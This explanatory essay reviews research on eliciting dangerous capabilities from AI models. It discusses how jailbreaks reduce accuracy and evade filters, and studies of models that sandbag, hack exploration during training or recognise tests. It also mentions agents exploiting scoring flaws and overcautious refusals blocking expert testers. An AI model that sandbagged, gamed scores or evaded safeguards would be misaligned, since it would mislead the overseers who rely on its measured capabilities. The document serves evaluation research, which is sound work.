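Jailbreaks impaired reasoning more than recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark requires by comparing the models' accuracy when they answered immediately and when they could reason first. The difference was 1 percentage point on the WMDP biology questions and 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On average across all the models, the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on the WMDP biology questions and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

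The researchers call this pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length. It is still a warning for testers, because diagnosing a failed experiment takes more reasoning than recalling a fact. A jailbroken model might do well on the exam questions and badly on the diagnosis, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it lacks practical skill.

Under the strongest attack in the study, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost just 2% of its accuracy on these benchmarks, and all three models that Anthropic protects with its specialised filters lost less than 5%. The researchers also tested the attack against those filters with 25 harmful biology prompts, and 92 to 100% of the exchanges got through. They did not grade the harmful replies for accuracy, so the accuracy and evasion results come from different questions. They also compared 135 variants of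 the attack and found that the ones that evaded the filter better did not reduce accuracy more.

Few testers will have an attack like that. Among the other jailbreaks that often got through, one reduced accuracy by 10 to 14%, and some reduced it by about a third. The loss a tester faces depends on the particular jailbreak they found. The average over all 28 jailbreaks is a poor estimate of that loss, because most of them do not defeat Anthropic's current filters.

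Jailbreaks also reduced performance more when the model had to work as an agent. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only variant of Opus 4.6 thirty open-ended biology tasks, which it carried out by using software tools and delegating parts of the work. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced that score by 40% on average, to about 35%, with individual reductions ranging from under 2% to about 76%. Even the jailbreak that had barely affected scores on exam questions lowered the score much more here. The researchers think it disrupted the agent's instructions, and that an attacker would adapt it to the setting.

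The 40% could be too high or too low. With five of the nine jailbreaks, the agent failed to maintain the jailbreak in between a quarter and three quarters of its turns, and a real filter would have flagged those turns. Maintaining it throughout might have reduced accuracy further. But the researchers adapted the jailbreaks in only one way, and a more skilled attacker might find a way that reduces accuracy less.

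### Correcting a jailbroken score

If a tester knows the tax, they can estimate what the model would have scored without the jailbreak:

baseline accuracy = accuracy under the jailbreak ÷ (1 − jailbreak tax)

Suppose a jailbroken model is right on 60% of the questions it answers. With a jailbreak tax of 7.7%, the average for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, its baseline is about 65%. With a tax of 33%, roughly the average for Haiku 4.5, its baseline is about 90%. If a company required strong safeguards before releasing any model with a baseline above 80%, this model would need them only under the second estimate.

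Low scores are even harder to correct. A model that scores 60% can have a tax of at most 40%, because its baseline cannot exceed 100%, but a model that scores 5% can have a tax of up to 95%. The 5% might come from a baseline of 5.4% and a tax of 7.7%, or from a baseline of 62.5% and a tax of 92%, the worst case that Nikolić and colleagues found. The correction is therefore least certain when the tester has found little, which is when someone is most likely to declare the model safe.

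Testers could reduce the uncertainty by measuring the tax themselves. They could ask the model harmless questions on the same subject with and without their jailbreak, much as Zhu and colleagues did, and apply the resulting tax to the hazardous questions. This would be much better than using another model's average, but it would still assume that a jailbreak reduces accuracy as much on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which neither study could test. A model that has learned to withhold details might still answer dangerous questions more vaguely after the jailbreak has stopped it from refusing outright.

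The multiple-choice format adds another error, because guessing limits how far a score can fall. Haiku 4.5 fell from 82% to 55% on the WMDP biology questions, a loss of 33%. Subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn from both scores raises the loss to 47%. Also, in half of the ten ways of asking, Zhu and colleagues sent the answer options in a second message that the jailbreak did not alter. Someone asking for a procedure has no list of answers to offer, so a jailbreak could degrade written advice more than these benchmarks suggest.

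Comparing a jailbroken model with an unrestricted version of the same model, on dangerous tasks that experts can grade, would settle this directly. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers access to unrestricted versions so that they could make this comparison. But a tester with that access can run the capability test on the unrestricted version and no longer needs to correct the jailbroken model's results.

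### What a jailbroken test can stand in for

A test of a jailbroken model can come close to a test of an unrestricted one when the model is strong, the questions are short and the jailbreak is good. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and that these extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. This is partly due to selection, because when the institute timed its attacks, it kept working until it had a jailbreak that met this standard of accuracy. The result therefore shows what a skilled team can eventually achieve, not how well a typical jailbreak works.

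The test also directly measures the performance an attacker would get with that jailbreak, which an unrestricted test cannot do. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking was more accurate on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 was without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore get better results by jailbreaking the stronger model than by using the weaker one. The researchers conclude that companies should not count on jailbreaks reducing a model's performance when they argue that it is safe to release.

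When a test with a jailbroken model finds little, it is a poor substitute for an unrestricted test. The model may lack the capability, the jailbreak may have made its answers worse, or the model may still have refused the questions that mattered most. Even a "universal" jailbreak need not work on every request. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of safeguards discussed below, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, so a jailbreak could meet that standard and still leave nearly a quarter of an expert's questions unanswered. For long tasks carried out by an agent, the only available measurements show that jailbreaks cause large and erratic losses in performance, so a low score is very weak evidence of what the model can do.

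A good jailbreak reveals nearly all of a strong model's capability on exam questions. With a poor jailbreak, a weaker model or a longer task, the test can miss much of the capability, and testers without an unrestricted version of the model for comparison often won't know how much.

Finding a good jailbreak also takes time. The UK AI Security Institute measured how long an expert in breaking safeguards needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. It took 10 minutes for the first model, using a method that was already public, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, and a virologist may well be a novice at breaking safeguards.

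A tester who plans to rely on a jailbreak may not find one for the best-defended models, and would then have only default access. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models. It found universal jailbreaks for two of them, at an estimated cost of less than $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and cautions that a skilled attacker could do better, so these results do not prove that the two models are secure.

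Searching for a jailbreak takes time that testers rarely have. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. A seven-hour search would take nearly a fifth of one person's five-day week, and the tester would still have to check how much the jailbreak reduced the model's accuracy. If the domain experts have to wait for a working jailbreak, they have less time to ask follow-up questions, check answers and try the problem another way.

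## Testing with the safeguards removed

A developer controls its model's training, so it can make a version that does not refuse instead of searching for a jailbreak. Domain experts can question that version from the first day. A bad answer could still have causes other than a lack of knowledge, and the developer has to rule them out before treating a low score as reassuring.

### How a developer tests a helpful-only model

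Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, at different points in training, and some can be helpful-only. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots, several with safety training, and the final release candidate.

A developer has to choose which snapshot of a model to use for each test. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September 2026 system card, refusals tended to lower the results of red teaming, uplift trials and automated tests about known biological weapons. The company therefore took several of the scores it reported from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Most of the human testers also used this snapshot, with web search, research tools and extended reasoning. Anthropic ran its automated tests about novel biological weapons on the final snapshot. An earlier passage of the card attributes all the results in the chapter to the final snapshot,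 so a reader could miss the difference.

The developer then compares the scores with benchmarks for notable capability. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above Anthropic's benchmark of 0.80. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic concluded from all its tests that the model may be able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one.

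A helpful-only snapshot can differ from the finished model in more than its refusals. Anthropic's was an earlier version, though the company considers it representative. It still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Red-teamers also complained that its plans were over-optimistic and that some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Anthropic saw some of these faults in Mythos 5.1 too but suspects they are worse in the helpful-only variant. If so, the test understates how good the finished model's advice would be to someone who got past its safeguards.

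When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign, the fully trained model refused. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the helpful-only version fell well short of the skill needed to run one on its own, so the refusals were not masking that ability. Two months later, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of concern. The company called that result inconclusive because the test used simulated targets instead of people and the scores were close to the maximum.

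### Training the model for the task

A developer can go further and train the model on the dangerous task itself. Suppose a company wants to know how well its model can diagnose failed dye syntheses like the indigo chemist's. It collects 60 failures whose causes are known, trains the model on 40 of them, and tests it on the other 20.

In supervised fine-tuning, the company writes out a correct diagnosis for each of the 40 failures and trains the model to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning, it needs only a way to score answers. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Both methods require new training for each capability, whereas one helpful-only model can be used for many tests.

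Companies were slow to test versions of their models trained for particular dangerous tasks. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, found that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that there was little public evidence that it had done so. A reader who helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022 replied that he had warned then that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers now use reinforcement learning to estimate dangerous capabilities before a release.

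### The argument for an upper bound

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines what would justify concluding that nobody could do much harm with a model when a well-run test without safeguards finds little. Redwood defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how much harm particular models will do in a particular setting. To get that bound, the developer replaces each thing it does not trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. A red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model, and a model that someone has pushed to do its best stands in for the model on its worst behaviour.

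How well the red team stands in for real attackers depends on its labour and skill. Redwood imagines 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might use the model and would be more skilled than most of them. The red team can also learn better techniques as outsiders publish them. It would compare much less favourably with a government weapons programme, and Redwood concedes that no red team can match everyone who might work on a model with public weights. Even against lone attackers, the bound applies only to current techniques, so the developer has to repeat the tests as techniques improve.

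It is harder to show that the model did its best. Redwood lists several tendencies that could lower a helpful-only model's score. The model might retain some aversion to harmful tasks. It might write what a typical person would instead of its best answer, for example by repeating the usual advice from a dyeing forum when it could work out the real fault. It might also be sandbagging, which means doing worse on a test than it could, either on purpose or because someone trained it to. The list has to include every tendency that matters, and a developer can't prove that it does.

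### What refusal removal leaves behind

Redwood expects helpful-only training to remove most of these habits, because training can correct any behavior that appears during it. If the developer includes some dangerous tasks, the model's aversion to harm will appear and training will reduce it. The occasional refusals from Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot suggest that this works well but not perfectly. Sandbagging is a bigger problem, because a model that held back on only a few important tests might never do so during helpful-only training.

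In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could catch a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. It left the other three honest but gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. A second team, which did not know which models were which, had to identify the sandbaggers.

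The second team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, much as a developer might to make a helpful-only version. Refusal rates fell to almost zero, but neither sandbagger's test scores improved, and most got worse. Some earlier studies had recovered hidden performance this way, though often with training examples much closer to the test questions. A developer therefore cannot take a refusal rate of zero as evidence that a model's scores reflect its full ability.

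The developer could argue instead that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood suggests looking for evidence that the model cannot think of sandbagging as a strategy, that its scores continue the trend set by earlier models, and that it fails more often on hard problems than on easy ones. Cedar, one of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models, shows how the last kind of evidence can mislead. They had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so it made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but it classified only one of the five models correctly and named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

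People had deliberately trained Cedar to sandbag, so its behavior is not evidence that models start sandbagging by themselves. The case does show that an evaluator can examine a sandbagging model at length and find nothing suspicious.

### Recovering a hidden skill

If a developer cannot rule out sandbagging, it can try to remove it by training the model on the task. To find out whether that works, researchers need a model with a hidden skill that they can measure independently. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers measured the hidden skill by testing the models with the password, then tried to recover it without the password.

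Supervised fine-tuning worked well when the examples were good. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Models that the researchers had locked from the start of training, rather than afterwards, needed two to four times as many examples, but fine-tuning unlocked them too.

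Taylor and colleagues later found the same with larger models. When they let the second team train the five models, one correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore Cedar's full performance on it. The team changed its mind about Cedar but still classified only two of the five models correctly. The team ran out of time to train the other sandbagger, Oak, on the hacking challenges where it was underperforming. The researchers later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points.

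The training also raised the scores of some honest models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, so the second team still believed it was sandbagging. This is a serious problem for detecting sandbagging but a much smaller one for measuring capability, because a developer should use the higher score whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train away any sandbagging without first trying to detect it.

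A higher score after training can also mean that the model has learned something new. In the same study, nearly every model became almost unbeatable at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because the computer opponent always made the same moves and a model could win by repeating the game it had seen. Oak's gain of 35 points was also suspiciously large, since the hidden trigger raised its score by only 13. Overestimating a model's skill is the safer error when setting an upper bound, but it could lead a company to restrict a model that has little dangerous skill of its own.

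### Where the training can fail

Developers can avoid teaching a model the answers by training it on different problems from those in the test, but the model might then hold back only on the test problems. Redwood gives the example of a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model is sandbagging on only one task and that task is in the test half, the training does not address the sandbagging.

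The experiments support this. Training Cedar on one kind of task usually improved its scores on others, because it was holding back on many of them. Oak held back only on hacking, and training it on other subjects did not raise its hacking score. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen both patterns. When they locked several subjects, training on one often unlocked the rest, even if each had its own password. Training on a subject that the lock had never covered was much less effective. The training examples therefore have to come from an area where the model is holding back, and the developer may not know where that is.

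Good demonstrations may also be hard to get. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than the weaker model but often fell far short of their own hidden ability, however many demonstrations were used. The researchers pointed out that this weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, for which the company had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

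Human experts face the same limit once a model is better than they are at part of a task. Redwood adds that a model's best strategy may be one no person would use. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants, and an agent trained to copy the humans might have done worse.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it can only reinforce good answers that the model produces. Greenblatt and colleagues used it to recover most of the hidden skill on coding tasks. They had less success in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it hardly ever reached a right answer.

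A model could exploit this by consistently avoiding good answers during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, to hold back in different ways on the WMDP biology questions, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. One version's accuracy rose from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to over 50%. Another version's accuracy stayed flat. A third version had a search tool and held back only when a label marked the question as part of an evaluation. Reinforcement learning improved its answers to unlabelled questions but made its answers to labelled ones worse.

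Supervised fine-tuning on correct demonstrations raised the score of the version with the search tool from 80% to 98% on the labelled questions in ten training steps. A developer who looked only at the flat result would probably have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. The researchers also recovered another locked model's coding ability by training it on a smaller model's solutions, after discarding the poor ones. The error-filled demonstrations in the 2024 study had not been enough, which suggests that a demonstration's correctness matters more than its author's general ability. Jang and colleagues regard these recoveries as a basic check, because a developer testing for a truly dangerous skill may have no correct demonstrations.

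Testers with access to a model's internal activity may also be able to recover hidden capabilities by changing that activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that finds a pattern of activity that differs between honest and sandbagged answers, and sets it to its honest value while the model runs. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance. The researchers could find the pattern with primary-school science questions and then use it to recover hazardous knowledge, so they did not need dangerous demonstrations. But the pattern depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, so a tester who does not know the cause might look for the wrong pattern.

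In nearly all of these experiments, people had trained the models to underperform deliberately. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbagged without being trained to might resist training in ways that theirs did not. Redwood replies in part that any rule against doing well should be simple enough for training to remove quickly, whatever its origin. The experiments make that plausible for supervised fine-tuning, but the flat results from reinforcement learning show that it does not hold for every kind of training.

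### Models that recognise a test

A model can't hold back only in tests unless it can recognise them. Redwood's author thought that models at the time could barely reason about sandbagging, and that prompting a helpful-only model would therefore be enough. That judgement is out of date, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that sometimes recognise when they are being tested. It also describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

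Such results depend heavily on the prompt. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts found by an automated search for ways to cause underperformance produced far more of it than hand-written prompts did. Passing a few hand-written checks for sandbagging is therefore weak evidence that a model will not sandbag.

Recent models recognise tests more often, though this has not yet had much visible effect on their scores. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in mid-2026, mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were modest. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found no sandbagging. However, the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its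 written reasoning, which the company treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, tried to provoke sandbagging in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by making it appear that high scores could lead to the removal of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the model still answered 99.6% to 100% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison versions. GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it does not sandbag, or because it recognised that it was being tested for sandbagging. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and only the second would be a reason to doubt its results on other tests.

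### How much elicitation is enough

Even a model that doesn't hold back needs the right tools and enough time to show its full capabilities. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety treats how much elicitation is enough as an open question. OpenAI holds that a capability claim is "only as strong as the elicitation behind" it.

A model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, stores its progress and lets it retry failed steps. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long session and kept the important details. The score also depends on how many tokens the model can use. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends describing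 such a score as a lower bound, as it did with its results for Astra.

This seems to contradict Redwood, which wants the same kind of test to provide an upper bound, but the two are compatible if they are bounds on different things. A score that is still rising is a lower bound on what the model could do with unlimited resources. It can also be an upper bound on what a particular group of attackers could do with the model, if they have less money, skill and time than the testers had. To use the score as either bound, a reader also needs to know the testing budget and which attackers the company had in mind.

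A low success rate can be misleading for the same reason. If an attempt costs $200 and one in twenty succeeds, each success costs $4,000 on average, which many attackers could afford. OpenAI suggests that, where testers can measure repeated attempts, they report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

More elicitation can also produce scores that are too high, because a model may find a way to get credit without doing the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the longest tasks a model can reliably complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded runs in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

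Redwood proposes that developers leave a safety margin between the measured score and the level they consider dangerous. Nobody has established how wide that margin should be, but the gains from larger budgets and from single demonstrations suggest that a few percentage points would not be enough.

The margin matters most when a company says that a model falls short of a threshold. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons and protects it accordingly, so a better harness would not change that decision. But stronger elicitation could overturn Anthropic's judgement that the model cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic based that judgement partly on the model's weak original ideas and on mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch.

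## What domain experts add to a test

A domain expert can choose the tasks for a capability test. In the indigo case, a chemist who knows that batches tend to fail at the last step will test the chatbot on that step. An expert can also get useful help from the model by asking precise questions and following up on the answers, and can judge whether those answers would work.

A company can split up these jobs by paying experts to write the questions, having its own engineers put them to the model, and grading the answers with software. The statement that "experts tested the model" is therefore hard to interpret without details of what they did and which version of the model they used.

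### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks can decide whether a model looks better or worse than a specialist. Two OpenAI tests of laboratory troubleshooting show this. In ProtocolQA Open-Ended, testers insert glaring errors into published procedures and ask the model how to fix them. For TroubleshootingBench, which appears in OpenAI's 2025 safety report *GPT-5*, scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory and invented three realistic failures for each. This produced 156 questions about 52 procedures that nobody can look up online.

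GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on the published procedures, below the 54% that OpenAI uses to represent a strong expert. On the scientists' own procedures, it scored 48%, above the strong expert's 36%. A tester who had used only the published procedures would have concluded that Astra was worse at troubleshooting than a strong expert.

Experts also tend to pick questions close to the real hazard, and a model's refusals can then make its score hard to interpret. OpenAI has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people in a field seldom write down. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal and partial answer counts as correct. That works out to 38 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 16 questions that Astra refused or only partly answered. The experts' benchmark is 80%, so whether Astra beats it depends on how those 16 questions are counted. OpenAI uses the higher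 figure to be cautious. Testing a version of Astra without refusals might have shown whether it beats the benchmark.

### The RAND study

Two studies from January 2024 tried to measure how much help people can get from a model. The models they tested are long out of date, but the studies are still useful for understanding what their designs could and could not show.

The first came from RAND, an American research organisation. Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* describes an exercise in which 15 teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. The teams wrote plans but did no laboratory work. They had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

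The main experiment used twelve of the teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot that the researchers call LLM A, and one had the internet and another chatbot, LLM B. The suggested team was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with experience of language models. All the teams received a short introduction to the chatbots that included some guidance on jailbreaking.

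Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1, for a wholly unworkable plan, to 9, for one without flaws. They gave provisional scores, then met for two days to hear the reasons for the lowest and highest scores before settling on final ones. The researchers combined the two kinds of score into one:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

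Viability is the geometric mean of the biology and operations scores, which penalises an unbalanced plan because a real attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 5 for biology and 1 for operations has an ordinary average of 3 but a viability of only 2.2.

Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and those from the teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, a difference of −0.22. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the 12 plans reached the satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023.

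The sample is too small to support that conclusion firmly. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the chatbots could have noticeably helped or hindered the teams without the study detecting it. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge this, estimating that they could have detected an effect of about one point but would have needed a sample ten times as large to detect one of 0.22.

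Refusals are a bigger problem for the conclusion. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, especially about biology, and its users went back to search engines. One team reported that it had "defaulted to using Google instead". For these teams, the study mostly measured the safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of what information LLM A could provide without them. The researchers note that they did not test any model without guardrails.

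LLM B answered more readily, but its users complained that it was slow and that they had to check its answers. One team that used it said they had got the information they needed, then received the lowest score of the 12. The chatbot may not have caused that team's errors, but a user's satisfaction is a poor substitute for a specialist's assessment of the result.

### The team that scored highest

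When the researchers saw the teams struggling to get help, they added a team skilled at jailbreaking. This team used LLM B on the third scenario and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. An obvious reading is that the chatbot could have helped all along, but only people able to defeat its safeguards could show this.

Mouton and colleagues checked the chat logs, consulted the team and instead attributed the plan's biological strength mainly to diligent reading of academic papers. The team also had not relied on jailbreaks or the chatbot for the plan's main tactics. The result is therefore poor evidence that jailbreaks gave the team dangerous help.

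Walsh's (2024) well-known critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* makes the jailbreaking explanation of the study look more plausible than it is. Walsh writes that the team was adept at interpreting the academic literature about language models, but according to RAND, the papers were about biology. Walsh also reports that the team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. That is true of the two main teams that had a chatbot for the same scenario, which averaged 2.81, but not of the internet-only team, which scored 3.57.

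The 5.24 is also less reliable than the other scores. The team started and finished late, so only four specialists scored its plan, and they did not meet to discuss their scores. Discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point gives 4.74, below the best main team's 5.11. However, the specialists considered that team's scenario biologically easier, and 4.74 would still be the highest score on the third scenario.

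The result also doesn't show the value of domain experts, because the members had no background in biology or operations. If anything, it suggests that capable people with weeks to read can make up for a lack of training, at least on paper. Two other added teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25 on the same scenario, despite having a chatbot. Background knowledge may therefore help, but with so few teams of each kind, the differences could equally come from the individuals in them. Mouton and colleagues conclude more modestly that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

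### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the other study, which tested individuals. The participants were fifty biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and fifty students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone attempted five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. Specialists graded the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

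| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that answers dangerous questions | Standard version |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Gain in completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |
| Conversations with a refusal or error | About 1% | About 10% |

None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for having made many comparisons. The correction requires stronger evidence for each result, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some large differences by chance. OpenAI adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome. It also points out that such corrections are meant to prevent false alarms, but that missing a real effect may be much worse in a test for danger.

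The gain in completeness is harder to interpret. People who had the model gave longer answers, and OpenAI suspects that the others sometimes found a detail but did not write it down. For accuracy, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task, even if they were correct. Walsh objects that someone who made one early error could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule makes sense for testing whether a procedure would work, because an early failure in a laboratory spoils everything after it, but it is less suitable for measuring how much a person learned from the model.

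The experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students', which might suggest that a model is most useful to people who already know the field. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with novices, offers the plausible explanation that experts can ask targeted questions and spot wrong answers. OpenAI did observe that its experts asked more detailed questions.

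But the experts also had a different version of the model. OpenAI gave them the research version partly because few of them used language models regularly, and they would otherwise have needed to know how to jailbreak one. The students had the standard version and spent considerable time trying to get around its safeguards. Refusals aside, the research version also gave longer lists and more figures in a sample of conversations.

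The difference between the two gains in accuracy is 0.63 points, and it has two parts:

0.63 = effect of unrestricted access for experts + effect of expertise with the standard model

To separate the effects of access and expertise, OpenAI would have needed a group of experts with the standard model. If that group had gained 0.25 points, like the students, the whole 0.63-point difference would have come from access, whereas a gain of 0.88 would have meant it all came from expertise. A gain of 0.50 would have meant 0.38 from access and 0.25 from expertise. The study had no such group, so its results are compatible with any of these splits. The 0.63 is also uncertain because the groups were small.

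### Separating expertise from access

A two-by-two design would answer the question. The researchers would recruit experts and non-experts, then randomly assign people in each group to a restricted or an unrestricted version of the same model. The two 2024 studies fit into the design like this:

| | Restricted model | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-experts** | OpenAI's students, and RAND's three added teams | Nobody |
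| **Domain experts** | RAND's main teams with a chatbot, but only roughly, since not every member was a biologist | OpenAI's experts |

Comparing the two versions within a row shows what unrestricted access adds for people with similar knowledge. Comparing experts with non-experts is harder, because experts would do better even without a model. The researchers would therefore also need an internet-only group in each row, making six groups in all, and would compare how much each group with a model gained over the internet-only group in its row.

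Suppose that in such an experiment on dye-making, non-experts gain 0.2 points from the restricted model and 0.5 from the unrestricted one, while experts gain 0.4 and 1.1. Removing the restrictions then adds 0.3 points for non-experts and 0.7 for experts, which would support the argument that experts in particular need unrestricted access. If it had added 0.3 points for both groups, unrestricted access would still give a better measure of capability, but there would be no special reason to give it to experts rather than non-experts.

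The experiment would be expensive because the extra benefit to experts is a difference between two differences, which takes about four times as many people to detect as a simple effect of the same size. With 25 people in each group, OpenAI could detect only very large effects.

Comparing RAND's teams with OpenAI's experts can't fill the gap, because the studies used different models, scoring and tasks. RAND's participants worked in teams for weeks on open-ended plans, while OpenAI's worked alone for a few hours on set questions. OpenAI suggests that its use of an unrestricted model may partly explain why it found a small benefit and RAND found none, but it also lists these other differences.

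Later tests give better evidence of how restrictions affect experts' work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran its own tests on a safeguarded version and a helpful-only version of GPT-5. OpenAI reports that the safeguarded version refused every prompt in the agent and long-form tasks. The helpful-only version attempted them and scored 0.825 out of 1 on one long design task.

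On SecureBio's exam questions, however, refusals were rare, and the helpful-only version did no better. It scored 38% on virology questions and 43% on questions about human pathogens, while the safeguarded version scored 41% and 54%. Unrestricted access therefore completely changed the results on one set of expert-written tests but didn't improve them on another. Removing refusals matters much more when an expert asks a model to do hazardous work than when the expert gives it an exam.

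These tests were mostly automated, so they do not show what happens when experts question a model themselves. In April 2026, three SecureBio scientists with 36 years of combined laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had turned off its biological filters but left the trained refusals in place.

Two of the experts had trouble finding out how much the model knew about their own areas of virology because it kept refusing to answer. On other topics, where it refused less, its answers were strong and accurate. The model often refused the questions that only these experts would think to ask, so refusals limited them most in the areas where their knowledge should have been most useful. This is the most direct evidence that refusals hinder experts in particular. SecureBio had no unrestricted version of the model to compare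 in this exercise, so it is unclear how much the experts missed.

Experts can still learn a good deal from testing a model with restrictions. In this test, one of the model's experiment plans closely resembled a real, unpublished follow-up study, which only someone who knew of that study could have noticed. The experts also saw that the model sometimes refused a request and then gave much of the help anyway. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work remained a critical concern.

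Testing an unrestricted model with expert users is also useful because some attackers will have experts. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Testing the model only with beginners would not show how much it could help these attackers.

### Judging whether an answer would work

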